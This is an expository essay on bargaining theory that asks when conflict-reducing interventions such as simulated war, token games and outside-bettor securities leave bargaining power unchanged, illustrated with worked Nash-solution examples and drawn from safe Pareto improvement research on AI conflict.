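# What it means for a conflict-reducing intervention to leave bargaining power unchanged

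## Bargaining, costly conflict and the aim of neutrality

A conflict-reducing intervention is any change to bargaining agents, their options or their rules that makes a breakdown of bargaining rarer or less costly. Examples include an arbitration clause in a labour contract and a treaty that keeps the worst weapons out of a war it cannot prevent. Such changes can also shift bargaining power, meaning each agent's ability to get favourable terms, because what a side can obtain depends partly on what would happen if the talks collapsed. Giving up the right to strike, for example, changes how a union bargains. When does an intervention reduce the cost of conflict without changing bargaining power?

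### The bargaining problem

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two individuals who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. Having several possible agreements can cause conflict, because each individual prefers some to others and may hold out for a minimum. This minimum is the agent's demand, and the agent lets bargaining fail if it can't get at least that much. If two demands add up to more than there is to divide, no agreement can satisfy both.

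Every possible agreement gives a pair of payoffs, one to each agent, so one can draw all the agreements as a region in the plane. The region's outer edge is the frontier, where neither agent can get more unless the other gets less. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the agents get if they never agree. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, describes the problem as a set S of feasible payoff pairs and a disagreement point s in S. Roth requires S to be compact (it is bounded and includes its edge) and convex (a lottery between two available agreements is also available).

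Nash then asked which agreement two rational agents should expect, and answered by laying down conditions. They will not stop at an agreement that both could improve on. If their situations are mirror images, they get the same. And if they would choose some agreement from a large set, they would still choose it from a smaller set that contains it. Since the units in which one measures an agent's utility are arbitrary, they should make no difference either. Nash proved that one agreement alone meets these conditions. With d_A and d_B for the disagreement payoffs and x_A and x_B for the payoffs under the agreement, it is the one that maximises the product of the two gains:

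(x_A − d_A) × (x_B − d_B)

When the agents divide something worth 1 and both value it in proportion to the amount they get, the frontier is the line x_A + x_B = 1 and the Nash solution becomes very simple. Each agent receives its disagreement payoff, and the two split what is left equally:

x_A = d_A + (1 − d_A − d_B) / 2

B's payoff follows in the same way. Nash notes that in this case, with money as a common medium, both bargainers make the same profit. An agent with less to lose from failure therefore gets better terms. If d_A rises by 0.1 and everything else stays the same, A's agreed payoff rises by 0.05.

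In Nash's 1950 paper, the bargainers are highly rational and know each other's preferences in full, so they agree. They also cannot hurt each other, because neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to situations involving threats.

A separate question is why rational parties fight at all. The standard treatment in political science is Fearon's (1995) *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Fearon argues that war is always inefficient ex post, because both sides would have done better to reach the same settlement without fighting. He finds two convincing explanations for why they fail to do so. A side may have private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or it may be unable to commit itself to a deal that it would later want to break. He also allows that some prizes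 may be indivisible, but finds this explanation less compelling because side payments and links to other issues can usually make a compromise possible.

Researchers on AI conflict add a cause that can operate even when everyone knows the facts. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems. Its article *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* describes two agents with different standards for an acceptable deal, one favouring the largest total benefit and the other the most equal split. Each may have committed itself to rejecting any deal that falls below its own standard, so that others cannot exploit it. More intelligence would not obviously help, because any common standard favours one of them, which makes choosing the standard another bargaining problem.

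### A running example

A and B are dividing a resource worth 1. If they fail to agree, they fight, and the winner takes all of it. A wins with probability p = 0.6. Fighting costs A 0.1 and B 0.3, whoever wins. The expected payoff from fighting is therefore 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 for A and 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 for B, so the disagreement point is (0.5, 0.1).

A prefers any share above 0.5 to a fight, and B prefers any share above 0.1, so both prefer every split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.9 to fighting. The width of that range, 0.4, is the sum of the two sides' costs of fighting. Such a range exists whenever fighting is costly, which is the basis for Fearon's argument that mutually preferable settlements exist under very broad conditions.

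The Nash solution splits the 0.4 equally, which gives terms of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. If one writes c_A and c_B for the costs and substitutes them into the formula above, A's terms come out as

x_A = p + (c_B − c_A) / 2 = 0.6 + 0.1

A gets 0.6 because it would win that often, and another 0.1 because a fight would hurt B more than it would hurt A.

This also gives B a motive to look tougher than it is. If A believed that fighting would cost B only 0.1, the same formula would give A 0.6 and B 0.4, so B would gain 0.1 by bluffing. A knows this and may not believe B. Suppose A insists on 0.7 while B holds out for 0.4. Their demands exceed the total by 0.1, and they go to war at a joint cost of 0.4.

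Suppose clashes of this sort happen 20% of the time, and A and B settle on the Nash terms the other 80%. The 20% is an assumption that doesn't come from Nash's theory. A can then expect 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66, and B can expect 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26. Each expects 0.04 less than if they always settled.

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the Nash terms | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
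| Expected winnings in a fight | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Cost of a fight | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Disagreement point | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Expected payoff with fights 20% of the time | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.92 |

The missing 0.08 is the waste, a fifth of the 0.4 that a fight destroys.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, gives simulated conflict as one of its main examples. The agents commit themselves to bargain just as they would have done anyway and, if bargaining fails, to run a simulated war and honour its result. In the case of A and B, a procedure that both trust names A the winner with probability 0.6, and the loser then hands over the resource. Neither side loses the 0.1 or the 0.3 to fighting, so failed bargaining is now worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent,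 but cautions that there are important disanalogies. This is a lot to ask of the loser, who must give up the resource without having lost anything on a battlefield, and Fearon's commitment problem returns if the loser can renege. The example assumes that neither side can.

If A and B keep making the same demands and settling on the same terms, they recover the whole 0.08, with A gaining 0.02 and B gaining 0.06. One could argue that this arrangement leaves their power unchanged, because A wins exactly as often as before and neither side asks for more than it used to. One could also argue that it changes their power, because A owed 0.1 of its 0.7 to B having more to fear from a fight, and B no longer has anything to fear.

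### Reasons to want neutrality

Even if both sides gain, it can matter who has become stronger. DiGiovanni gives two ways a conflict-reducing intervention can backfire, both through its effect on what the sides demand.

An intervention may lead the parties to raise their demands, which makes conflict more likely. Suppose an intervention weaker than simulated war halves the joint loss from a fight, from 0.4 to 0.2. If fights still occur 20% of the time, the expected waste falls from 0.08 to 0.04. But if the smaller loss emboldens both sides until bargaining fails 40% of the time, the waste returns to 0.08, and any higher failure rate makes the intervention harmful. Simulated conflict avoids this problem among agents that take part, because bargaining failures between them waste nothing. But an agent that has raised its demands because it counts on a simulation may carry them into a dispute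 with someone who will fight for real.

An intervention may also lower an agent's demands, which leaves that agent open to exploitation. Suppose an arrangement ends all fighting between A and B but leads B to accept 0.2. Their payoffs now total the full 1 because nothing is lost to fighting, but B gets less than the 0.26 it could expect when there was a one-in-five chance of war.

An agent that foresees this has good reason to refuse. Even with fighting abolished, A will not knowingly accept less than 0.66 or B less than 0.26, which leaves 0.08 to divide between them. An agent might therefore consent to an intervention that is not strictly neutral, since peace can be worth a small loss of position. But the margin is only as large as the expected waste from fighting, so it is small when fights are rare. If A and B fought 5% of the time, it would be 0.02.

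The sides may not even agree on what the margin is. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) illustrate this in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* with the game of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve and disaster follows if both dare. If each player expects the other to swerve, each thinks it is already getting its best outcome. Neither then sees any benefit in tossing a coin to decide who swerves, even though the coin toss would prevent disaster. Asking the players what they expect does not help much, because a player who wants better terms will claim to expect a win whatever it believes. An intervention that clearly leaves everyone's bargaining position unchanged lets the parties avoid arguing about what each expected.

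The designer of a neutral intervention also does not need to work out how strong the agent's underlying bargaining position is. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) lists this among the attractions of surrogate goals, which are goals added to an agent so that threats target them instead of what its principal values.

### From threatener-neutrality to the definitions of 2026

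The idea of neutrality in this literature grew out of work on threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post. That post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, also appeared on the Center's blog in February 2018.

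Baumann calls a change in an agent's goals threatener-friendly if it makes threats against the agent more attractive, threatener-hostile if it makes them less attractive, and threatener-neutral if it does neither. He wants such changes to be as close to neutral as possible. A hostile change makes threateners worse off, which gives them a reason to punish such moves by harming what the agent originally cared about. A friendly change helps extortionists gain resources, and because threats destroy value overall, that is bad in expectation for most agents. Baumann concedes that the case against hostile changes is not conclusive, and that a firm policy of never giving in might be valuable. His term covers only the appeal of making a threat, which is one side of one kind of bargaining, and he offers no way to measure it.

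*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021; full journal version 2022) sets out the more general theory. A safe Pareto improvement, or SPI, is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every agent at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. In the paper's opening example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each can send an army or only its leader, and each can demand the desert or refrain. Sending only the leader is never wise, because an armed neighbour will invade, but if both countries send armies and demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. The two parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions and cannot predict how the commissions will play.

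The parliaments can still improve matters. Each tells its commission to leave the army at home and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war, provided the other parliament does the same. The commissions now face a game with the same structure as before, and Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that they will play it the same way. If so, where there would have been a war, two leaders without armies now make incompatible claims to a desert. The parliaments don't need to estimate how likely war was or decide who deserves the oil.

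The parliaments in that story have no probabilities to work with. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) extends this work to agents that have beliefs about each other and maximise expected utility. These agents act through programs that can respond to each other's code. If their demands conflict, the programs run a renegotiation routine that looks for an outcome better for both. Simulated conflict is an SPI that uses this kind of renegotiation.

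DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda defines "preserve bargaining power" to mean that each party makes the same demands as in its original strategy. The technical appendix calls this property demand preservation and adds two stricter conditions, which concern what an agent would have demanded if its counterpart had stayed out of the arrangement. It credits Baumann's threatener-neutrality as an inspiration for one of these conditions. DiGiovanni presents all of these as working definitions and is not confident that they will survive further thought.

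Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for a new game that keeps the strategic structure of the old one and makes no outcome worse for anyone. One of their examples is a version of Chicken. If both players dare, each gets −9. If one dares and the other swerves, they get 5 and 1, and if both swerve, each gets 3. By committing to certain joint actions and side payments, the players can replace every payoff v with 0.5v + 2.5. Now each gets −2 if both dare, they get 5 and 3 if only one dares, and each gets 4 if both swerve. A player who preferred one gamble to another in the old game still prefers it in the new one, so neither has a reason to play differently. But a player who swerves alone now gets 3 instead of 1, while the one who dares still gets 5, so whether their relative power is the same depends on what one measures.

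### Three tests

One test is whether the intervention leaves the status-quo outcome distribution unchanged except for the waste. This distribution consists of the outcomes that would occur without the intervention and their probabilities. For A and B, it describes how much of the resource each ends up with, and how often.

Another test is whether the intervention has changed the disagreement point, which is what failing to agree is worth to each side, in a way that would shift the terms of an agreement in one side's favor.

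One can also ignore the route and compare expected shares. An agent's expected share is its expected payoff as a fraction of the expected total, and an intervention is neutral on this test if it leaves both shares unchanged. Without the simulated war, A's share is 0.66 out of 0.92, or about 72%, and B's is about 28%.

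## Neutrality to the status-quo outcome distribution

An intervention is neutral to the status-quo outcome distribution if every outcome that would have occurred without it has a counterpart under it. The counterpart must have the same probability and the same winner, and it must be no worse for anyone.

The disagreement point of (0.5, 0.1) is an average over the two possible results of a fight, so applying this to A and B requires considering each result separately. If A wins, A holds the whole resource but has lost 0.1 in the fighting, while B has nothing and has lost 0.3. If B wins, A has nothing and has lost 0.1, while B is left with 0.7. Fights happen 20% of the time and A wins 60% of them, so A wins a fight in 12% of all cases and B wins one in 8%.

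| Outcome | Probability | Payoffs (A, B) with real fights | Payoffs (A, B) with simulated fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 80% | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| A wins a fight | 12% | 0.9, −0.3 | 1, 0 |
| B wins a fight | 8% | −0.1, 0.7 | 0, 1 |

Simulated conflict passes the test if A and B clash as often as before and keep the same peaceful terms, since neither side then does worse in any row.

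Tossing a fair coin for the resource whenever A and B failed to agree would not be neutral in this sense, because B would win half of their disputes instead of 40%. Neither side would have reason to object, since each would expect 0.5 from a failure to agree, which is exactly what A now expects from war and far more than B now expects.

For this test, the simulation only has to match the probabilities of the real war's outcomes. It doesn't matter whether the side that wins the simulated war would have won the real one, which nobody can check. The theory of SPIs uses a stricter condition, a rule that links each outcome of the old situation to particular outcomes of the new one.

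### Matching the outcomes of two games

Such a rule is called an outcome correspondence. It is a claim that if agents would reach a given outcome in the old game, the same agents would reach a particular outcome in the new one. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a new game is an SPI on an old one exactly when some outcome correspondence that never makes any player worse off holds between them. Whether a change is an SPI therefore depends on which correspondences one accepts.

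They rely on two. Players never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that does worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, so deleting it makes no difference to how they play. And players treat isomorphic games alike. Two games are isomorphic if one can pair up their actions so that each player's payoffs in the new game are a positive affine function of its payoffs in the old one:

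new payoff = m × old payoff + b, with m > 0

The numbers m and b can differ between players, but each player's m and b must be the same at every outcome. Such a function stretches and shifts a player's payoffs without changing how the gaps between them compare, and an expected-utility maximiser's choices depend only on those comparisons.

Isomorphism alone doesn't make the new game better, so one has to check each outcome separately. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example that doubles every payoff and adds 4, which improves any payoff above −4 and would worsen any payoff below it.

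Chicken with Concede, an example from Sauerberg and Oesterheld, illustrates every step. It adds an action for Player 2, Concede, to the earlier game of Chicken, in which each payoff v became 0.5v + 2.5. If Player 2 concedes, Player 1 gets 8 and Player 2 gets 0, whatever Player 1 does. Swerving always gives Player 2 at least 1, so it strictly dominates conceding, and one can delete Concede to get ordinary Chicken.

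The players then commit to settling the matter through a token game. Each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The words have no consequences of their own, but the players have promised to take particular actions in the real game depending on which words they wrote.

| On the papers | Old payoffs | New payoffs | What the players then do |
|---|---|---|---|
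| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots: both really dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| Only Player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays it 3 |
| Only Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays it 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays it 4 |

Concede is useful here because it produces a total of 8, more than any outcome the players would have reached by themselves. The rescaling leaves their incentives unchanged, since in both the old and new games a player is indifferent between daring and swerving if it thinks the other will dare with probability 1/6.

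The 5/12 chance of a real collision preserves the players' incentives. If they always took the 8 and shared it after both had written "dare", they would avoid the collision, but daring would become less dangerous relative to swerving, and there would be no reason to expect them to write the same words as before.

Simulated conflict does not preserve the structure of the game in this sense. It leaves the payoffs from peaceful agreements unchanged and improves only the payoffs from failed bargaining. No positive affine function can do that, because one that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves them all unchanged. B, for instance, now risks much less by holding out for more. The correspondence between real and simulated fights therefore depends on the agents' commitment to bargain as they would have without simulation, and isomorphism does not support it. The parliaments of Aliceland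 and Bobbesia avoided this problem by telling their commissions to dislike a harmless clash as much as a war.

### Why the players need no shared forecast

Suppose someone must choose whether Alice and Bob will play Chicken or receive $5 each. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) use this case to show why comparing games is hard. The better choice depends on how one expects Alice and Bob to play Chicken, and game theory has no accepted way to predict that.

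The difficulty disappears when every outcome has a counterpart that is at least as good for each player. If a player gives each counterpart the same probability it gave the old outcome, its expected payoff cannot fall, whatever those probabilities are. Two players can therefore both approve the intervention even if their forecasts contradict each other.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), which introduced this kind of token game, illustrates the point with two countries disputing a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If one sends its navy and the other makes an announcement, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. If both send their navies, each gets −10. Suppose each country expects to get close to 5. No outcome gives both countries that much,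 so no single deal can satisfy both.

A token game can. Each payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, so the country that would have got 0 now gets 2 and the other keeps its 5. The countries produce the (5, 2) with a lottery over outcomes in which both claim the entire seaway and only one sends its navy. These outcomes pay 8 and −1, but neither country would normally risk them, because a country that alone claims the other's territory provokes international outrage. (For two navies the paper gives −5.5, where its own formula gives −4. An even lottery between two navies and two announcements would supply the −4, so the example survives.)

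The players must agree on the value of each outcome, including a fight. A and B don't need to agree that bargaining fails 20% of the time, but if a lottery is to replace their war, they need to agree that A would have won with probability 0.6. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton state this agreement as a condition in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. A good simulation requires less agreement, because sides that disagree about the odds can still both trust the same procedure.

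The two assumptions about play can also fail. Oesterheld and Conitzer caution that deleting dominated actions is usually safe only if the representatives cannot make further binding commitments, delegate again or play repeatedly. An agent that will face the same opponent again may well choose an action that leaves it worse off now. Treating isomorphic games alike is plausible for agents that respond only to payoffs, but less so for people, who may be more willing to dare in a game on paper than in a real confrontation at sea.

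### When one player gets the whole gain

In Asymmetric Chicken, Sauerberg and Oesterheld change only Player 1's payoff when it dares and Player 2 swerves, from 5 to 6. There is no Concede action, but the players can still pay each other. The best available SPI turns each of Player 1's payoffs v into 0.8v + 1.2 and leaves Player 2's payoffs unchanged.

| | Old payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
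| Both dare | −9, −9 | −6, −9 |
| Only Player 1 dares | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| Only Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 |

Player 2 cannot gain at any outcome. The outcome (6, 1) already has the largest total in the game, so neither player can gain there without the other losing, and both payoffs must stay the same. Player 2 has other payoffs both above and below 1, and an affine function that keeps 1 fixed can raise those on one side only by lowering those on the other. Player 1 can gain because 6 is its highest payoff, so all its lower payoffs can move up towards 6. The outcome (1, 5) limits this gain because its total is one short of the maximum, so Player 1's payoff of 1 can rise to 2 and no further. No other SPI using token games with payments gives either player more at any outcome.

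The intervention passes the neutrality test. Each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before, and Player 1 should get its way exactly as often. If bargaining power is the ability to get favourable terms in this game, the intervention hasn't changed it.

The case against calling the change neutral is that Player 1 now loses only 6 in a collision while Player 2 still loses 9, so if they meet again in a different dispute, Player 1 will on average arrive richer. Player 2 also has no positive reason to sign. It might ask for a fee, but a fee payable at every outcome would leave Player 1 with less than 6 when it dares and Player 2 swerves, so the arrangement would no longer be safe for Player 1. It seems right to call the change neutral with respect to how the game is played, but it does not divide the benefits evenly.

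Lopsided gains can arise without payments too. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study agreements in which players destroy some of their own payoff, and they prove that in two-player games where plain token games offer no SPI, such agreements can help only one player.

### Selling the waste to an outsider

The outside-bettor scheme comes closer to treating the players evenly, because it adds the same amount to every payoff of every player. The players create a security, a contract whose payout depends on the token game's result, and sell it to someone with no stake in the dispute.

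In ordinary symmetric Chicken, the players' payoffs total −18 if they collide and 6 at every other outcome. The players promise to carry out an outcome with a total of 6, whatever they write on their papers. They then make payments so that each ends up with what the outcome on the papers would have given them, and the holder of the security gets the remainder. If both write "dare", they don't collide, but together they owe the holder 24, so each still ends up at −9. If they write anything else, the holder gets nothing.

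A bettor who expects each player to dare with probability 1/6 should value the security at 24 × 1/36, or 2/3. If the bettor pays that, each player receives 1/3 however the game goes. If the bettor's forecast is right, the players' combined expected payoff rises from 16/3 to 6. The bettor does need probabilities and is taking an ordinary gamble.

The sale must not affect how the players play. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the players make no other commitments before the sale, because otherwise they could raise the price by promising to be reckless. The bettor also has no other dealings with the players. The price stays hidden until after play because it would reveal the bettor's forecast.

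A and B would sell a security that pays its buyer 0.4 whenever bargaining fails. If it failed, they would not fight, but they would hand over enough that failure was still worth 0.5 to A and 0.1 to B. With failure 20% of the time, the security is worth 0.08, so each side gets 0.04 from the sale. A then expects 0.70 and B expects 0.30. Unlike a simulated war, this leaves failure exactly as unattractive compared with agreement as it was before.

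### The SPI selection problem

Simulated conflict gives A 0.68 and B 0.32, so A prefers the outside bettor and B prefers the simulation, though both arrangements pass the test.

These are two of many possibilities. A and B could add a payment after each simulated fight, of up to 0.3 from B to A or up to 0.1 from A to B, and every outcome would still be at least as good for both as a real fight with the same winner. Depending on the payment, A's expected payoff could range from 0.66 to 0.74, with B's correspondingly falling from 0.34 to 0.26. The equal split of the bettor's money is also a choice, since any other fixed division would preserve the structure of the game just as well.

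Oesterheld and Conitzer named this the SPI selection problem. If the agents insist on different improvements, they may end up with none, and DiGiovanni describes this danger as a return of the bargaining problem that SPIs were meant to solve. Macé and colleagues give a case that fits A and B, in which one side accepts only a lottery that matches its chance of winning the war and the other accepts only an even lottery. Bargaining power matters here again, but A and B are arguing over 0.08 instead of the whole resource. If they can't agree, they are left with the status quo.

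Macé and colleagues offer a partial solution. They construct strategies that guarantee each agent at least what it would get from the efficient agreement it likes least, without requiring the agents to coordinate on how to divide the gains. This requires agents that commit independently and with perfect credibility, and mild assumptions about their beliefs. The guarantee doesn't help A and B, because the peaceful agreement each likes least gives it nothing, while even a real war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.1 to B. It helps when both sides would rather surrender than fight. If war cost A 0.7 and B 0.6, it would be worth −0.1 to A and −0.2 to B, and the guarantee would raise both to at least 0.

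Sauerberg and Oesterheld tried to measure how hard the choice among SPIs is in general, using random two-player games. For each size from 3 to 9 actions per player, they generated 50,000 games with payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and computed the SPIs that different kinds of commitment make possible. They then treated the choice among these SPIs as a bargaining problem whose disagreement point is playing the original game. They measured an SPI's value to a player by the player's average gain, assuming that all outcomes that survive the deletion of dominated actions are equally likely.

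| Kind of commitment | Games with an SPI | Only one player can gain | Both have the same favourite | Favourites conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| New goals for delegates | 6.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| New goals with payments | 12.1% | 0% | 4.7% | 7.4% |

Payments make safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) about five times as common in token games, but in 71% of the games where an SPI exists, only one player can benefit. These are usually games of asymmetric Chicken.

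The appendix also reports how much a player gives up when the two players prefer different SPIs. In token games with payments, a player who accepts the other's favourite SPI gets on average 9% of the most it could have gained. At the Nash solution it gets 62%. When the players instead give their delegates new goals, as Aliceland and Bobbesia did, and make no payments, the figures are 46% and 82%. So the commitments that most often produce an improvement also tend to leave the players more to disagree about. This makes sense because a payment that helps one player takes the same amount from the other.

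These figures probably understate the difficulty. The calculation assumes that each player knows what every SPI is worth to the other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld acknowledge that an SPI's value to a player depends on private beliefs about how the original game would go, which players may misreport. Random payoffs also lack the pattern of a real dispute, so the percentages are more useful for comparing the methods than for estimating how often an actual conflict would allow an SPI.

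### Practical limits of simulated conflict

Whoever runs the simulation needs to know how strong each side is, and part of that strength may be secret. Suppose B's 0.4 chance of winning depends on a flaw in A's defences that B can exploit once. The simulation can account for the flaw only if B discloses it, but if A learns of it before the result becomes binding, A can repair it. If B doesn't disclose the flaw, the simulation will underestimate B's chance of winning. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) conclude in *Causes of War* that when the sides have private information about the balance of power, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace.

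Bias is hard to guard against because a side can lose a good deal from it and still prefer the simulation to war. Both sides' agreement to a simulation is therefore no evidence that it is neutral. A real war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.1 to B, so any simulation that gives A between a 50% and a 90% chance of winning is at least as good as war for both. If the operator set A's chance at 75%, B would lose an average of 0.15 of the resource to the bias each time bargaining failed, but it would still have reason to take part.

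The agents will also prepare for whatever the simulation rewards. If fights occur 20% of the time, raising one's simulated chance of winning by 5 percentage points is worth 0.01, so an agent should sacrifice up to that much for it, even if the preparation would be useless in a real war. When both agents do this, they use up part of the 0.08 they had saved. Real arms races are wasteful too, but they at least reflect real strength.

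Real commanders retreat or surrender when their losses become too great. If losses in the simulation have no real consequences, a side that would have given up early has no reason to, and the odds will drift away from 0.6. The simulation would reproduce the war only if its commanders acted as though the losses were real.

The loser of the simulation still has an army and may prefer to fight. Complying gives the loser 0, while a real war is worth 0.1 to B and 0.5 to A. The penalty needed to make up the difference is therefore five times as large for A, which makes the stronger side harder to bind. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest reputation and the courts as ways to enforce promises whose breach others can observe, and refusing to hand over a territory is observable. But a court that can punish a small state may have little power over a large one.

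*A high-level model of AI bargaining* sets these matters aside by assuming fully credible commitments and no private information, on the expectation that relaxing these assumptions would not change much for interventions such as SPIs. That looks too optimistic for simulated conflict. Suppose enforcement works against B but not against A, so A takes everything if it wins the simulation and fights a real war if it loses. Failed bargaining is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 to A and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 to B, which is less than the 0.1 B would get by fighting a real war from the start.

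## Neutrality to the disagreement point

Simulated conflict raises the value of failed bargaining from 0.5 to 0.6 for A and from 0.1 to 0.4 for B. Both sides know this when they bargain, so the terms each can hold out for may change even if bargaining never fails.

On the strictest reading of neutrality, an intervention must leave the disagreement point unchanged. This rules out every intervention that reduces the losses from conflict, because at least one side would then have a better disagreement payoff. It still allows interventions that make conflict less likely. For example, if B is bluffing about how much it would lose by fighting, a mediator who can verify the true figure may prevent a fight without changing what either side would get from one. Selling a security to an outside bettor also meets this standard, once one subtracts the 0.04 that each side receives regardless of how the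 bargaining turns out.

A looser reading lets the disagreement point move as long as the agreement it supports stays the same. Simulated conflict and weapons treaties might satisfy this reading. But applying it requires a theory of which agreement each disagreement point supports, and bargaining theories differ on that.

### How each side's costs affect the terms

In the running example, the Nash terms give A its chance of winning plus half of the difference between the two sides' costs, p + (c_B − c_A) / 2. If an intervention saves A an amount s_A in each fight and saves B an amount s_B, A's terms change by

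(s_A − s_B) / 2

The probability of winning has dropped out. If a treaty doesn't change the odds of winning, whether it favours A depends on how much each side saves, measured in units of the resource, and not on who would win the war.

The table applies this to three interventions. The last two columns assume that bargaining still fails 20% of the time and that A and B otherwise settle on the new Nash terms.

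| Intervention | Costs (A, B) | Disagreement point | A's terms | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Remove all costs | 0, 0 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Halve both costs | 0.05, 0.15 | 0.55, 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Cut each cost by 0.1 | 0, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.28 |

Halving both costs saves a total of 0.2 per fight, as does cutting each by 0.1. But halving saves B three times as much as A and moves the terms by 0.05 in B's favour, because a percentage cut shrinks the gap between the two costs, which had favoured A. Equal absolute cuts leave that gap unchanged, so they are always neutral here. Equal percentage cuts are neutral only if the costs were equal to begin with.

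A would refuse to have all the costs removed if it expected the terms to change in response. Its expected payoff would fall from 0.66 to 0.60, even though the two sides together would gain 0.08. Simulated conflict passed the previous test because the agents had committed to making the same demands as before. If they bargain afresh, A loses all the advantage it had from B's greater fear of war.

The same result follows from any bargaining theory in which neither side accepts less than its disagreement payoff, not only from Nash's. B would reject the old terms, which give it only 0.3, because letting the talks fail and going to the simulation is now worth 0.4 to it. Failure is worth 0.6 to A, and no agreement can give one side more than these amounts without giving the other less, so A must get 0.6.

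The old terms can more easily survive a partial cut. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) discusses a game from Nash's 1953 paper in which each player makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, and both get their disagreement payoffs if the demands are incompatible. Every efficient split that both sides prefer to failure is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its demand alone. With both costs halved, this covers every split that gives A between 0.55 and 0.75, so A and B could keep settling at 0.7 and 0.3 out of habit. Nash narrowed the possibilities by adding a little shared uncertainty about how much there is to divide. As this uncertainty shrinks, the equilibria with some chance of agreement approach his solution. The table therefore describes bargainers who have fully adjusted to the new disagreement point, and people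 with an established convention may respond less.

### The line of neutral disagreement points

In the running example, every disagreement point that supports terms of 0.7 and 0.3 satisfies one equation:

d_A − d_B = 0.4

With A's payoff on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical, these points form a straight line that rises at 45 degrees and ends at the agreement. The line passes through the original point (0.5, 0.1) and through (0.6, 0.2), the result of cutting each cost by 0.1. The simulated war's point, (0.6, 0.4), lies off the line.

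Equal cuts must stop at (0.6, 0.2), where A has no costs left to cut. All the remaining waste is B's cost of 0.2. An intervention can remove that too and stay neutral, but only if B gives A half of the extra saving by paying A 0.1 after every simulated fight. Failure would then be worth 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, the same as agreement, because the line meets the frontier only at the agreement itself. An intervention that removes all the waste of conflict and is neutral in this sense must therefore leave both sides indifferent, on average, between agreeing and failing to agree.

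Setting the right payment requires knowing B's costs, and B has reason to understate them. If B could persuade everyone that a fight costs it only 0.1, the two sides' costs would look equal and B would owe nothing.

The same construction works for frontiers of other shapes. Suppose that at the agreed point, giving A a tiny amount more costs B s times as much. Moving along the frontier then raises the first factor of Nash's product and lowers the second. At the maximum, the two effects cancel, which requires

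(x_B − d_B) / (x_A − d_A) = s

The neutral disagreement points therefore lie on a straight line with slope s through the agreement. In the running example, s is 1 because B loses whatever A gains.

At a corner, the frontier has no single slope, so a whole wedge of disagreement points supports the same agreement. Suppose a rule caps A's share of the resource at 0.7. If an intervention then removes only A's cost of fighting, the disagreement point becomes (0.6, 0.1). This would normally raise A's share to 0.75, but the cap keeps it at 0.7. An intervention can thus be neutral because something else prevents the stronger side from using its new strength.

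The line between the disagreement point and the agreement can help define Nash's solution. *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms* (Peters and van Damme, 1991) gives a set of conditions that only Nash's solution satisfies, without using Nash's condition about choices from smaller sets. The main condition is that moving the disagreement point part of the way along this line toward the agreement doesn't change the agreement.

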